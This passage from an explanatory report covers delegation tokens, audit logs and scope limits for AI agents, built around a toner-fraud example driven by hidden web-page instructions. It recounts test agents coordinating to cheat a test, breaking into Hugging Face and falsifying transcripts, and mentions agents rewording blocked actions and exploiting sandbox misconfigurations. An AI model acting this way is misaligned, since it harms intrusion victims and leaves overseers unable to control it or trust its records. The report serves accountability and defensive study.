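| Linked identity tokens | The director's and the agent's |
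| Signature | Made with the director's private key |

An honest supplier would make six checks before accepting an order:

1. **Signature.** The supplier gets the director's public key from a source it trusts and checks the signature. If the check fails, someone has altered the token or signed it with a different key.
2. **Issuer.** The login provider confirms that the identity token belongs to the firm's finance director. The supplier still has to judge whether a finance director can buy things for the firm.
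3. **Agent.** The agent proves that it holds the private key for its own identity token, usually by signing a random number that the supplier has just sent. A program that had merely copied the tokens could not do this.
4. **Purpose.** Toner counts as printer stock, but a laptop does not.
5. **Limit.** The order costs $5,000 or less.
6. **Expiry and cancellation.** The token is still in date, and the firm has not withdrawn it.

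A dishonest supplier would skip these checks, but the payment company could run them before paying. All eight fraudulent orders would still pass, because the director signed the token, the right agent presented it, and each order was for $5,000 of what the supplier called toner. The token doesn't list approved suppliers or limit the number of orders.

Even so, the token would help the payment company a great deal. An employee, the agent or a thief with the firm's password could log in, but a thief with only the password could not produce the agent's signature. The firm could hardly deny that the agent was its own, or that a $5,000 toner order was within the limit.

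The token can protect the firm too. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison*, the singers did not know about the private limits on the agent's authority. A supplier that has read the purchasing agent's token knows the limit, so it could not reasonably believe the agent had authority to place a $7,000 order. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for courts to rely on apparent authority.

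They also point to a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one does not follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A payment company that agreed to check tokens, but paid for a $7,000 order without checking them, could therefore lose its claim.

### When one agent delegates to another

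The purchasing agent might ask a price comparison agent for help, and that agent might ask a third to reserve stock. The main published standard for recording such handovers is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

Under this standard, an agent sends its token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token for the next step. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent that is now acting. Earlier agents appear in further "act" fields nested inside it:

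```
acting for: purchasing firm
  act: stock agent
    act: price comparison agent
      act: purchasing agent
```

When deciding whether to allow the request, the supplier must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor. The standard treats the nested agents as "informational only", so the supplier is not allowed to refuse the request on the grounds that it distrusts the price comparison agent in the history. One reason for this rule is that an "act" field identifies an agent without recording its permissions or an expiry date. Another is that the authorisation server has presumably already approved the handover.

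A court could still use the nested names as evidence of how the task reached the stock agent. However, the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating this history over several exchanges (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). If one company's server drops the price comparison agent from the record, the supplier may never know that the agent took part.

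### Checking that authority has only shrunk

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed from one agent to another can shrink but never grow. In some newer designs, a supplier can check this offline, without contacting an authorisation server. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a working prototype in which each agent adds a signed block to the token. For the printer task, it would work like this:

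1. The firm signs the first block, which allows the purchasing agent to order or reserve printer stock worth up to $5,000.
2. The purchasing agent adds a block that allows the price comparison agent to reserve stock worth up to $1,000.
3. The price comparison agent adds a block that allows the stock agent to reserve toner worth up to $600.
4. The supplier checks every signature with public keys it already has, then checks that the request complies with every block.

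If *S*₀ is the set of actions the firm allowed and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets in the later blocks, then:

Authority of the last agent = *S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

The symbol ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. Adding another set can remove actions from this overlap but cannot add any. The lowest spending limit applies, which here is $600. If the price comparison agent wrote $6,000 in its block, the whole token would fail the check.

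Prakash's prototype can evaluate fairly complex rules at each step, such as allowing a tool only if the request came from an agent inside the company. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a simpler method that compares sets of permissions and checks signatures. This method needs less software, but the supplier can check only limits that somebody has expressed as a set.

The type of signature also affects how useful the token is as evidence. Macaroons, an older kind of token that supports attenuation, require the checker to share a secret with the issuer. A payment company that held this secret could have forged the firm's token, and the firm could argue this in a dispute. Public-key signatures let the payment company check the token without being able to forge it.

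All these methods still depend on suppliers interpreting a limit such as "office supplies" the same way the firm does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says such designs need, among other things, standard vocabularies and adoption by the services that agents use. It also warns that the agreement on narrowing authority at each step comes from a few early papers.

### Delegation chains and delegation receipts

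In 2026 engineers submitted many proposals to the IETF to fill these gaps. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a fuller history to the "act" field. Each entry would record which agent delegated to which, when, and optionally what limits applied. The authorisation server must sign each entry, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, a hacked server could not forge a delegation by itself, and the delegating agent's owner would find it hard to deny a real one.

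The server could also stop and ask the user to approve a handover, for instance when an agent first delegates to a new agent. But the signatures in the chain come from servers and agents. The link to the original human approval is a reference number, such as the number of a consent record, and some systems may leave it out. A supplier could then have excellent evidence that the purchasing agent delegated to the price comparison agent, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the firm had authorised the purchasing agent.

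*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign an approval, called a receipt, before the agent runs. The system records the receipt in an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot change existing ones unnoticed. The receipt lists permitted and forbidden actions, a start and end time, and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions to the agent. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text of the instructions, so any change to them produces a different code.

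This matters most when the principal and the deployer are different. Suppose the purchasing firm hires a procurement service, which later changes the agent's instructions to favour a supplier that pays it commission. The delegation chain could look normal, but the new instructions would not match the fingerprint in the firm's receipt. The firm could use the mismatch to argue that the procurement service should bear the loss. If the bias was in the instructions from the start, they would match the fingerprint, and the firm would have to read them to find it.

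Two other proposals show that the field is unsettled. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would let one program give another a narrower token without contacting the authorisation server each time. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards rather than defining new protocols. Parecki, an engineer at the login company Okta, co-wrote both this draft and the delegation chain draft.

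None of these drafts is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet draft, and each version expires within six months. The June delegation chain draft expires on 8 December 2026, Nelson's June version expires a week later, and the version Li's group posted on 24 July expires on 25 January 2027. Liu's and Li's groups are seeking standard status for their proposals, but Nelson is not seeking it for the receipts.

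The IETF group responsible for OAuth has struggled to keep up. IETF minutes (2026) from a meeting on 1 June record 32 relevant drafts in six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. Participants asked whether to combine those seven or whether it was "way too early". A proposal called Transaction Tokens was further along. By June the group had adopted it and begun its final review, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page. But it carries a user's identity between services within one trusted domain, so it would help the purchasing firm trace requests through its own systems but would not give an outside supplier any proof.

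### Speed and adoption

Checking a token takes very little time. In Prakash's tests, verifying a token with no handovers took between 0.05 and 0.19 milliseconds, depending on the programming language. Each handover added about 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and a chain of five still took less than a millisecond to verify. When one agent delegated to another using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds.

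The prototype also rejected all 100 attempts to widen an agent's authority and, in a separate test, all 600 attacks of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but did not stop an agent from delegating more times than its token allowed or from leaving out the reason for a handover. Prakash chose attacks that the design addresses, so these results show that the software works as intended but are weaker evidence of how it would handle an inventive attacker.

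Few agents have this protection by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular kits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, for eight protections, including a record of who delegated what and a way to narrow authority at each step. None of the kits provided any of the eight without extra work by the developer. The Model Context Protocol offered some protection but did not narrow authority between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this finding. However, Prakash cites a scan by another security company, Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers checked who was connecting.

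VotalAI says its commercial product already applies the same principles, although the paper's measurements come from a separate demonstration program. A firm can therefore give its agents delegation tokens now, but a supplier that required them would turn away most of the agents that visit it.

### Stolen keys

A valid signature proves that someone used the finance director's key. If a thief copied the key from the director's laptop, the thief's tokens would look exactly like real ones. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing agents' actions back to a human, explicitly excludes stolen signing keys from the threats it covers and treats them as a problem of day-to-day security.

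A stolen token is less dangerous than a stolen key if the token works only for one agent. Dantuluri and Sundi built software that rejected a stolen token when a different program presented it. But the software accepted the token when the attacker could also impersonate the token's agent, so protecting the token also depends on protecting the agent's identity.

*SUDP* (2026) proposes giving an agent permission for a single operation instead of a reusable password or key. A thief who broke into the purchasing agent might then find only a permission for one toner order that had already been used. The drawback is that somebody has to authorise every order.

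Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the US, an electronic signature counts as a person's only if it was that person's act, so the signature alone is not conclusive. A claimant can try to prove that it was the person's act by showing how reliable the security procedure was. The payment company would have a strong case if the director's key was in a device that required a fingerprint, but a weaker one if the company hosting the agent held the key and could sign for the director.

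### Turning plain language into permissions

South and colleagues want the user's signature to show that the user knowingly granted the agent its powers. If the user approved the grant without reading it, the signature is weak evidence of that, and the token can misstate what the user wanted. Contract law normally binds people to what they sign even if they haven't read it, so not having read the grant may not help a firm in court.

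The mistake can happen when software turns an instruction into a rule. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's request into precise permissions for the user to review. Suppose the finance director writes, "Keep us stocked with toner, but don't spend more than about $5,000." The director means $5,000 in total, but the model writes "printer stock, maximum $5,000 per order". The director sees the right product and the right number, misses "per order", and approves.

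The paper acknowledges that users can miss such errors, especially in long lists of permissions. Terms such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. A permission that was right in January can be wrong by June if the firm has since added new files or accounts. An attacker might also manipulate the model that does the translation, so that the firm signs a harmful permission.

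South and colleagues do not think plain-language instructions alone are reliable enough. They would base permissions on resources, such as named files, websites and accounts, because ordinary software can check whether an agent tries to open a particular file. It is much harder to write a rule for a task such as "find good toner at a fair price". A firm could list ten approved suppliers, but the agent could still buy the wrong toner from one of them.

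Nelson would not write the permissions in plain language at all. The agent first runs the task in a test environment with no access to anything real, while software records what it tries to use. The user then reviews a plain summary and signs the permissions they want to grant. The summary could show that the purchasing agent tried to use the payroll system, which it does not need. But if the test run contained no malicious web page, the agent would probably place one sensible order, and the director would see no reason to limit the total.

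### Valid orders that nobody wanted

A token also does not show why the agent acted. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a payment protocol that requires a chain of signatures for each purchase. When they put misleading text in product descriptions, shopping agents often chose items that did not match the user's request, and the signatures on the resulting purchases were still valid. Each of their three attacks worked more than half the time on the models that the protocol's sample agents use by default.

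In the printer example too, the hidden instructions do not change the director's signature or the token. Prakash says that the token cannot deal with an agent that misuses permitted tools.

A total limit in the token would not necessarily have helped either. In Prakash's design, software checks each request against the spending limits without adding up earlier requests. The firm could change the token to read "maximum $10,000 in total", but a supplier that saw only its own orders would not know what the agent had spent elsewhere. Some other system has to keep the running total and refuse the third order.

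Nelson's receipts can list trusted sources of instructions, such as the user. The software should then refuse any action prompted by another source. This would stop the eight orders if the software could tell that the web page prompted them. But the agent has to read web pages to compare prices, and its decision to order toner may depend on both the employee's request and what it read. The software cannot easily attribute such a decision to a single source.

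### Cancelling a token

Suppose the agent places its first fraudulent order at 9:05 a.m. and another every ten minutes. The firm notices after the second order and cancels the agent's authority at 9:20. The firm's further losses depend on how the payment company checks the token.

If the payment company checks only the signature, limits and expiry time, the token in the example stays valid until 5 p.m., and the remaining six orders go through, costing $30,000. If the token expired at 10 a.m., only four of the six would go through, costing $20,000. If the agent needed a new token every five minutes, the firm's server could refuse to issue one, and the next order would fail.

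Prakash prefers tokens that expire in less than an hour to a system for cancelling them. *AGENTCAP* (2026) takes the stricter approach of checking at every use whether anyone has cancelled any part of the chain. That would have stopped all six orders, but only if the payment company could reach an up-to-date record of cancellations. Without one, it would have had to reject genuine orders or risk accepting cancelled tokens. Nelson lets users decide this in advance by marking a receipt so that nobody may accept it without an online check.

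The IETF's OAuth group is also working on Token Status List, a common format for publishing whether tokens are still valid, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. Even with a good list, an agent that checked its authority at the start of a long task might keep working after the firm withdrew that authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that cancellation interrupt agents that are already running. It also warns that when a firm shuts down a supervising agent, the agents under that supervisor may continue.

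Under US agency law, withdrawing an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, so a supplier that reasonably believes the agent still has authority may be able to enforce an order placed after the firm cancelled the token. The firm would also have to prove that it cancelled the token at 9:20, before the third order arrived, and not at 9:30.

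## Do audit logs show what happened and who is responsible?

The purchasing firm cancelled the agent's token at 9:20, before the third printer order. To prove this, it needs a record of the cancellation time that other people have reason to believe. An audit log can provide one, but only if it contains the right facts and nobody has altered it.

### What a useful record holds

A basic log might contain only "9:05, purchasing agent, order placed". That is too little to settle most disputes. A fuller record would add provenance metadata, the permission the agent relied on and the outcome:

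| Field | Entry for the first printer order | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 7 | Identifies which of the firm's agents acted |
| Model version | The developer's January release | Lets an investigator test the same model |
| Instruction | "Restock the printers", from a named employee | Shows what the firm asked for |
| Inputs | Every page the agent read, including the one with hidden instructions | Shows what could have influenced the order |
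| Tool call | Order for $5,000 of toner from a named supplier | Shows what the agent did |
| Authority used | The finance director's token | Shows whether the order was within the limits |
| Approval | None | Shows whether a person agreed |
| Result | Order accepted and paid | Shows what the loss was |

An audit log should record whether an approval could have stopped the action, as well as whether it was given, as Wang (2026) proposes in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*. Some systems hold an order until a manager answers. Others import the record after the order has gone out, so the manager's approval changes nothing. A log with only a yes-or-no field would show "approved" in both cases.

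### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five properties that a system needs before an auditor can decide whether an agent broke a rule and who was responsible:

- Action recoverability: the log includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database search fails if it omits what the agent searched for.
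- Lifecycle coverage: the log includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a reworded version. Without the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell that the agent may have been getting round the policy.
- Policy checkability: the log contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can follow the chain from the user through each agent and tool to the result.
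- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect later changes to the log.

Policy checkability has an awkward consequence. Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for orders from new suppliers, but its log has no field for approvals. The log could hold a million entries and an auditor still could not say whether the agent had followed the rule. In symbols, if a rule π needs a field that is missing from every relevant record in the log *L*, then:

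π(*L*) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable", a third answer besides "complied" and "violated". In court, the party with the burden of proof usually loses on an undecidable question.

Nian and colleagues rate a log's integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can edit the log unnoticed. At level 1, they can add entries but not delete or reorder them. Level 2 links the entries mathematically so that edits can be detected, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check for themselves.

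The paper treats all five properties as necessary for a defensible audit, but courts regularly decide cases on partial records and witnesses' memories. A log that lacks one of the five would still give a firm some evidence, though weaker.

A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. This is only indirect evidence about logs, since the scan looked for security flaws and not for missing records. Several of the six are research projects, so commercial products may do better.

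Stronger evidence comes from tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis checks the call against the firm's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and signs a record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The researchers had selected the attacks, so this result does not show how Aegis would handle unfamiliar ones. The test is more informative about speed. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply.

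Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. Their method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it matched only 22% to 24%, though other methods matched at most 4%. The method works only if someone builds in the pattern beforehand, and a firm careful enough to do that would probably have kept logs.

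### When a log cannot show whose task it was

Aegis recorded which agent made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that an investigator cannot in general work out that chain from ordinary logs.

Suppose the finance director asks the purchasing agent to restock toner, while the office manager asks it to order welcome packs for new staff. The agent works on both tasks at once, using the same office supplier:

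| Time | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Reads the supplier's catalogue | 1 |
| 9:02 | Reads the staff address list | 2 |
| 9:03 | Places an order | 2 |
| 9:04 | Emails the address list to the supplier | 1 |

A trace is a label that monitoring software gives to actions that trigger one another. If each trace matches one task, trace 1 could be the toner task, which would mean the agent leaked the addresses while working for the finance director. But the log would be identical if the agent had read the catalogue and placed the order for the director, then sent the addresses so that the supplier could deliver the manager's welcome packs.

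The general proof works the same way. Let *E* be the recorded events and *R* the true assignment of those events to delegations. The log does not record *R*, so if there are at least two delegations, some other assignment *R*′ would produce the same log:

Log(*E*, *R*) = Log(*E*, *R*′), although *R* ≠ *R*′

The log alone cannot show which assignment is true, because it leaves out the delegation. An investigator may still be able to make a good guess. If the agent does one task at a time, timestamps are enough. A civil court needs only the more likely explanation, and here it might well decide that the addresses were for the welcome packs.

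Guessing gets harder as agents do more at once. Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents carrying out three kinds of work. In one kind, the typical delegation split into 35 groups of actions with no recorded link between them. In another it split into 55, and in the third the actions stayed together. Numbering each session does not solve this, because a retry can start a new session and a second agent has its own.

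Their solution is a gateway, which is software that sits between the agents and their tools:

1. When a person delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier for it and links the identifier to that person's verified identity.
2. The gateway attaches the identifier to every tool call the agent makes for the task.
3. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link back to the original.
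4. The gateway translates each tool's actions into common terms, such as "read", "write" and "share".
5. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks its origin as unknown.

An investigator could then retrieve everything that any agent did for the office manager's task. The identifiers can also reveal when an agent goes beyond its task. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, searches the customer database, opens a confidential table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. These four actions look unrelated in separate logs, but a shared identifier links them all to the request for a sales summary.

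The gateway cannot record anything an agent does by another route. Like a delegation token, it also cannot show whether anyone wanted the result, so all eight printer orders would appear under the employee's request for toner.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed log

A log with every field filled in is still poor evidence if the firm could have edited it before handing it over. The usual protection is a hash function, written *H*, which calculates a short code from a text, like the fingerprint that exposes changed instructions in Nelson's delegation receipts. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, software calculates each record's code from the record itself and the code before it:

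h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Suppose the firm's log has one record for each of the eight orders. The last code, h(8), then depends on all eight records. If someone changes the supplier's name in record 3, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets codes from h(3) through h(8) that don't match those in the log.

However, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace h(3) to h(8) with new codes that match the edited record. Deleting the last three records is even easier, because the first five still form a valid chain. Signing the log doesn't prevent either change if the firm holds the signing key, because the firm can sign the new version too.

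The remedy is outside anchoring, which means regularly sending the latest code to someone the firm does not control, such as a timestamping service.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain with outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Edit record 3 only | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edit record 3 and recalculate the later codes | Hidden | Exposed, if the outsider holds an original code from record 3 or later |
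| Delete records 6 to 8 | Hidden | Exposed, if the outsider holds a code from record 6, 7 or 8 |
| Never record the eighth order | Hidden | Hidden |

Anchoring would also solve the firm's problem with the cancelled token. If its software had recorded the cancellation at 9:20 and sent the latest code to a timestamping service a minute later, the firm could prove that the record existed before the third order arrived at 9:25.

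An order missing from the log can be found only by checking someone else's records. The payment company would have its own entry for the eighth order, so comparing the two logs would reveal the gap. But if an agent deletes a file on the firm's own server, there may be no second log to compare.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents running on a personal computer. The log uses a Merkle tree, in which software combines the records' hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one hash covers the whole log. The owner can prove that a record belongs to a log of 10,000 by supplying only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A firm could therefore prove to the payment company that an order was in its log without revealing the other records.

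On a fast desktop computer, logging an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. That is plenty for one person's agents, though a large company might need more. Tests with 100,000 records were impractical because the software loaded every hash each time it added a record, but Zhang expects better engineering to fix this. In a tampering test, Zhang recorded five actions, then edited the third directly in the database. The altered record failed the check against the original code.

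The design has gaps that matter in a dispute. When an agent runs a program, the log records the result the agent reports without verifying it. The log also omits actions that the system refused, so an agent that tried a forbidden action fifty times might leave no record of it. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator could stop the software, change the records and rebuild the tree, and that detecting this would require external anchoring.

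### What investigators could reconstruct at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is an unusually detailed test of what agents' records can show. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some had tasks they could not complete as instructed. Agents found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat the test, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

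METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

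The investigators found from these records that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The investigators also worked out the order of the main events and which agents had coordinated the others. To check for gaps, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

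Other points stayed uncertain:

- The transcripts gave no time for each action. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact ones.
- Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. The investigators also never learned why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.
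- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

The falsified transcripts show a limit of hash chains, which protect a record only after it has been written. If an agent can tamper with the process that writes the log, the chain will preserve a false entry. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot access it.

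Identifying individual agents also took work. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of its research agents shared one credential for an internal system until early July, so a login did not show which agent had made it. On the message board, any agent could post under any name. After one accidentally posted as another on 13 July, at least 19 agents began to publish keys for signing their messages. METR found that one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

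It took both companies' records to connect the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

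OpenAI had also received an earlier warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test that were using an internal system as a message board. The staff decided the test did not have to stop. The records showed what the agents were doing, but the people reading them did not see how serious it was.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of motive

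A log that includes a model's written reasoning seems to offer a running account of why the agent acted, which no employer has for a human employee. At Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the test's target, not Hugging Face's systems. In a human employee's diary, such a sentence would be strong evidence of deliberate wrongdoing.

The link between text and action is less certain with a model. A model writes its reasoning by the same process it uses to write anything else, and nobody can yet reliably check whether the stated reason caused the action. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote "this supplier offers the best value" before each of the eight orders. The sentence might describe why the agent placed the order, or it might be a plausible explanation the agent produced after the hidden instructions had determined its choice.

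A model may also write differently if it has learned that someone grades its reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Even so, one agent's reasoning included a question about whether anyone was recording its thoughts.

The text is also easy to misread. The investigators first thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project, but later learned that it was part of an agent's name. In another case, an agent sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the summary had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying.

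METR's figures on motive need the same caution. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and marked 97 as interested in how the test was scored. It also marked 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several of these motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Written reasoning is more useful for detecting trouble. According to OpenAI, the software it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Written reasoning that a manager has read can also help prove what a firm knew, as can any other log entry the manager has read.

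An experiment would be better evidence of why the agent acted. An investigator could give the same model the same instruction and web pages a hundred times, then do another hundred runs without the page that held the hidden instructions. If the agent placed repeated orders only when that page was present, the page almost certainly caused them. The experiment requires the exact inputs and the same version of the model. METR could not have run this test on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and locked it away after the incident.

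### How long to keep the records

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face within about nine days of the first intrusion, helped by Hugging Face's public announcement. Many victims will take longer to complain, and by then a firm that keeps its logs only for the EU's six-month minimum may have deleted the evidence. The UK's planned duty to preserve evidence could not restore deleted logs.

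Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete logs early. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and the firm keeps 400 kilobytes of text for each, enough for a long web page. That is about 146 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing six years of records would cost less than $18 a month. Reading them costs far more. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free.

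Data protection law is a stronger reason for deletion. An agent's inputs can include customers' addresses, medical details and private emails. UK and EU laws forbid firms from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and people can often ask a firm to erase it. The firm may keep what it needs for legal claims, but it cannot justify keeping every email for six years just because someone might sue over one.

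Erasure also conflicts with a hash chain, because deleting a record looks the same as tampering with it. The firm can avoid this by storing personal data, such as an email, separately and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete the email without breaking the chain. Zhang's log works partly this way, storing hashes of the inputs and outputs of the programs an agent runs. The drawback is that, once the email is deleted, the hash can only be used to check whether a copy somebody else kept is genuine, not to recover the email.

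A firm could therefore keep some fields longer than others. It might delete the full text of web pages and emails after a year but keep the order, the authority, the approval and the hashes for six years, the usual English time limit for contract claims. For the printer orders, a court could still see what the agent bought and under whose authority. The hidden instructions would be lost unless the supplier's web page survived elsewhere.

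The hardest problem is that the firm has an incentive to keep poor records. In the printer example, poor records were worth $26,000 to the firm, far more than it would save on storage. The same incentive discourages firms from letting outsiders investigate. METR says it knew that a critical report might make AI companies less willing to invite such inquiries, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions the report would answer. OpenAI set the dates the report would cover, could remove non-public information, and allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts of the agents' original reasoning.

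METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI voluntarily gave investigators access to its records, and California sued it over the same incident less than three months after METR's report appeared. Lawyers at other companies might now advise against giving the same access unless the law requires it.

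## Can an agent be held within its scope?

A good log would help the purchasing firm and the payment company argue about the eight printer orders afterwards, but a limit on the agent's scope could have prevented most of those orders. Whether such a limit works depends largely on where the firm puts it.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

Suppose the firm writes "never spend more than $10,000 a day" in the agent's instructions. Hidden instructions on a web page the agent reads may override that rule. The firm could instead have its payment software add up the day's orders and refuse any that would take the total over $10,000. The web page could not change that limit, because the payment software does not read web pages.

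Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes the same distinction for deletions. Telling a model to "always ask before deleting" is much weaker than having separate software hold the deletion. Muruaga cites tests by the security company Gray Swan, which recorded 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model followed planted instructions at least occasionally, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate adds up. If an agent met one such attack on each of 250 working days, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

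1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

Instructions are still useful because they can cover wishes that are hard to turn into software rules, such as "buy at a fair price". They are also evidence of what the principal wanted.

### Ways to enforce a scope

The main principle is least privilege, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s. It would let the purchasing agent read price lists and order toner, but not open the payroll system. Short-lived credentials also limit how long access lasts, so a token the agent finds in an old file has probably expired. A budget caps the agent's total spending.

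A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) does this with an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can access. The kernel gives the agent channels only to the functions its task needs. An agent that only reads a calendar has no channel for sending email, so an attacker who took complete control of the agent still could not use it to send email.

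Someone still has to set up the isolation correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software in recent internal tests, but did find that models had taken advantage of configuration mistakes in some sandboxes.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent research and sort the methods into four families:

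| Family | What it does | In the printer example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | Turns a task or company rule into checks that software can apply | "Restock the printers" becomes a list of products, suppliers and amounts |
| Identity and delegation | Ties permissions to a particular agent and the person it acts for | The finance director's token names the purchasing agent |
| Action and resource enforcement | Checks operations where they take effect | The payment software refuses a $7,000 order |
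| Information-flow control | Tracks data after the agent has read it and restricts its use | An unknown web page can supply a price but cannot decide who gets paid |

A limit can get lost between these stages. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an assistant to send a summary to Alice. The software that issues the credential records only a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the same summary to Bob. To prevent this, the designer has to make sure that:

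Effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the principal approved

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Overly strict controls satisfy this condition but block useful work.

### Why the right permissions are hard to know in advance

The purchasing agent's needs are fairly predictable, but many agents' needs are not. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. But the list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent also needs to read the inbox and use Slack. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The genuine reason for more access and the malicious one therefore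 both reach the agent by email.

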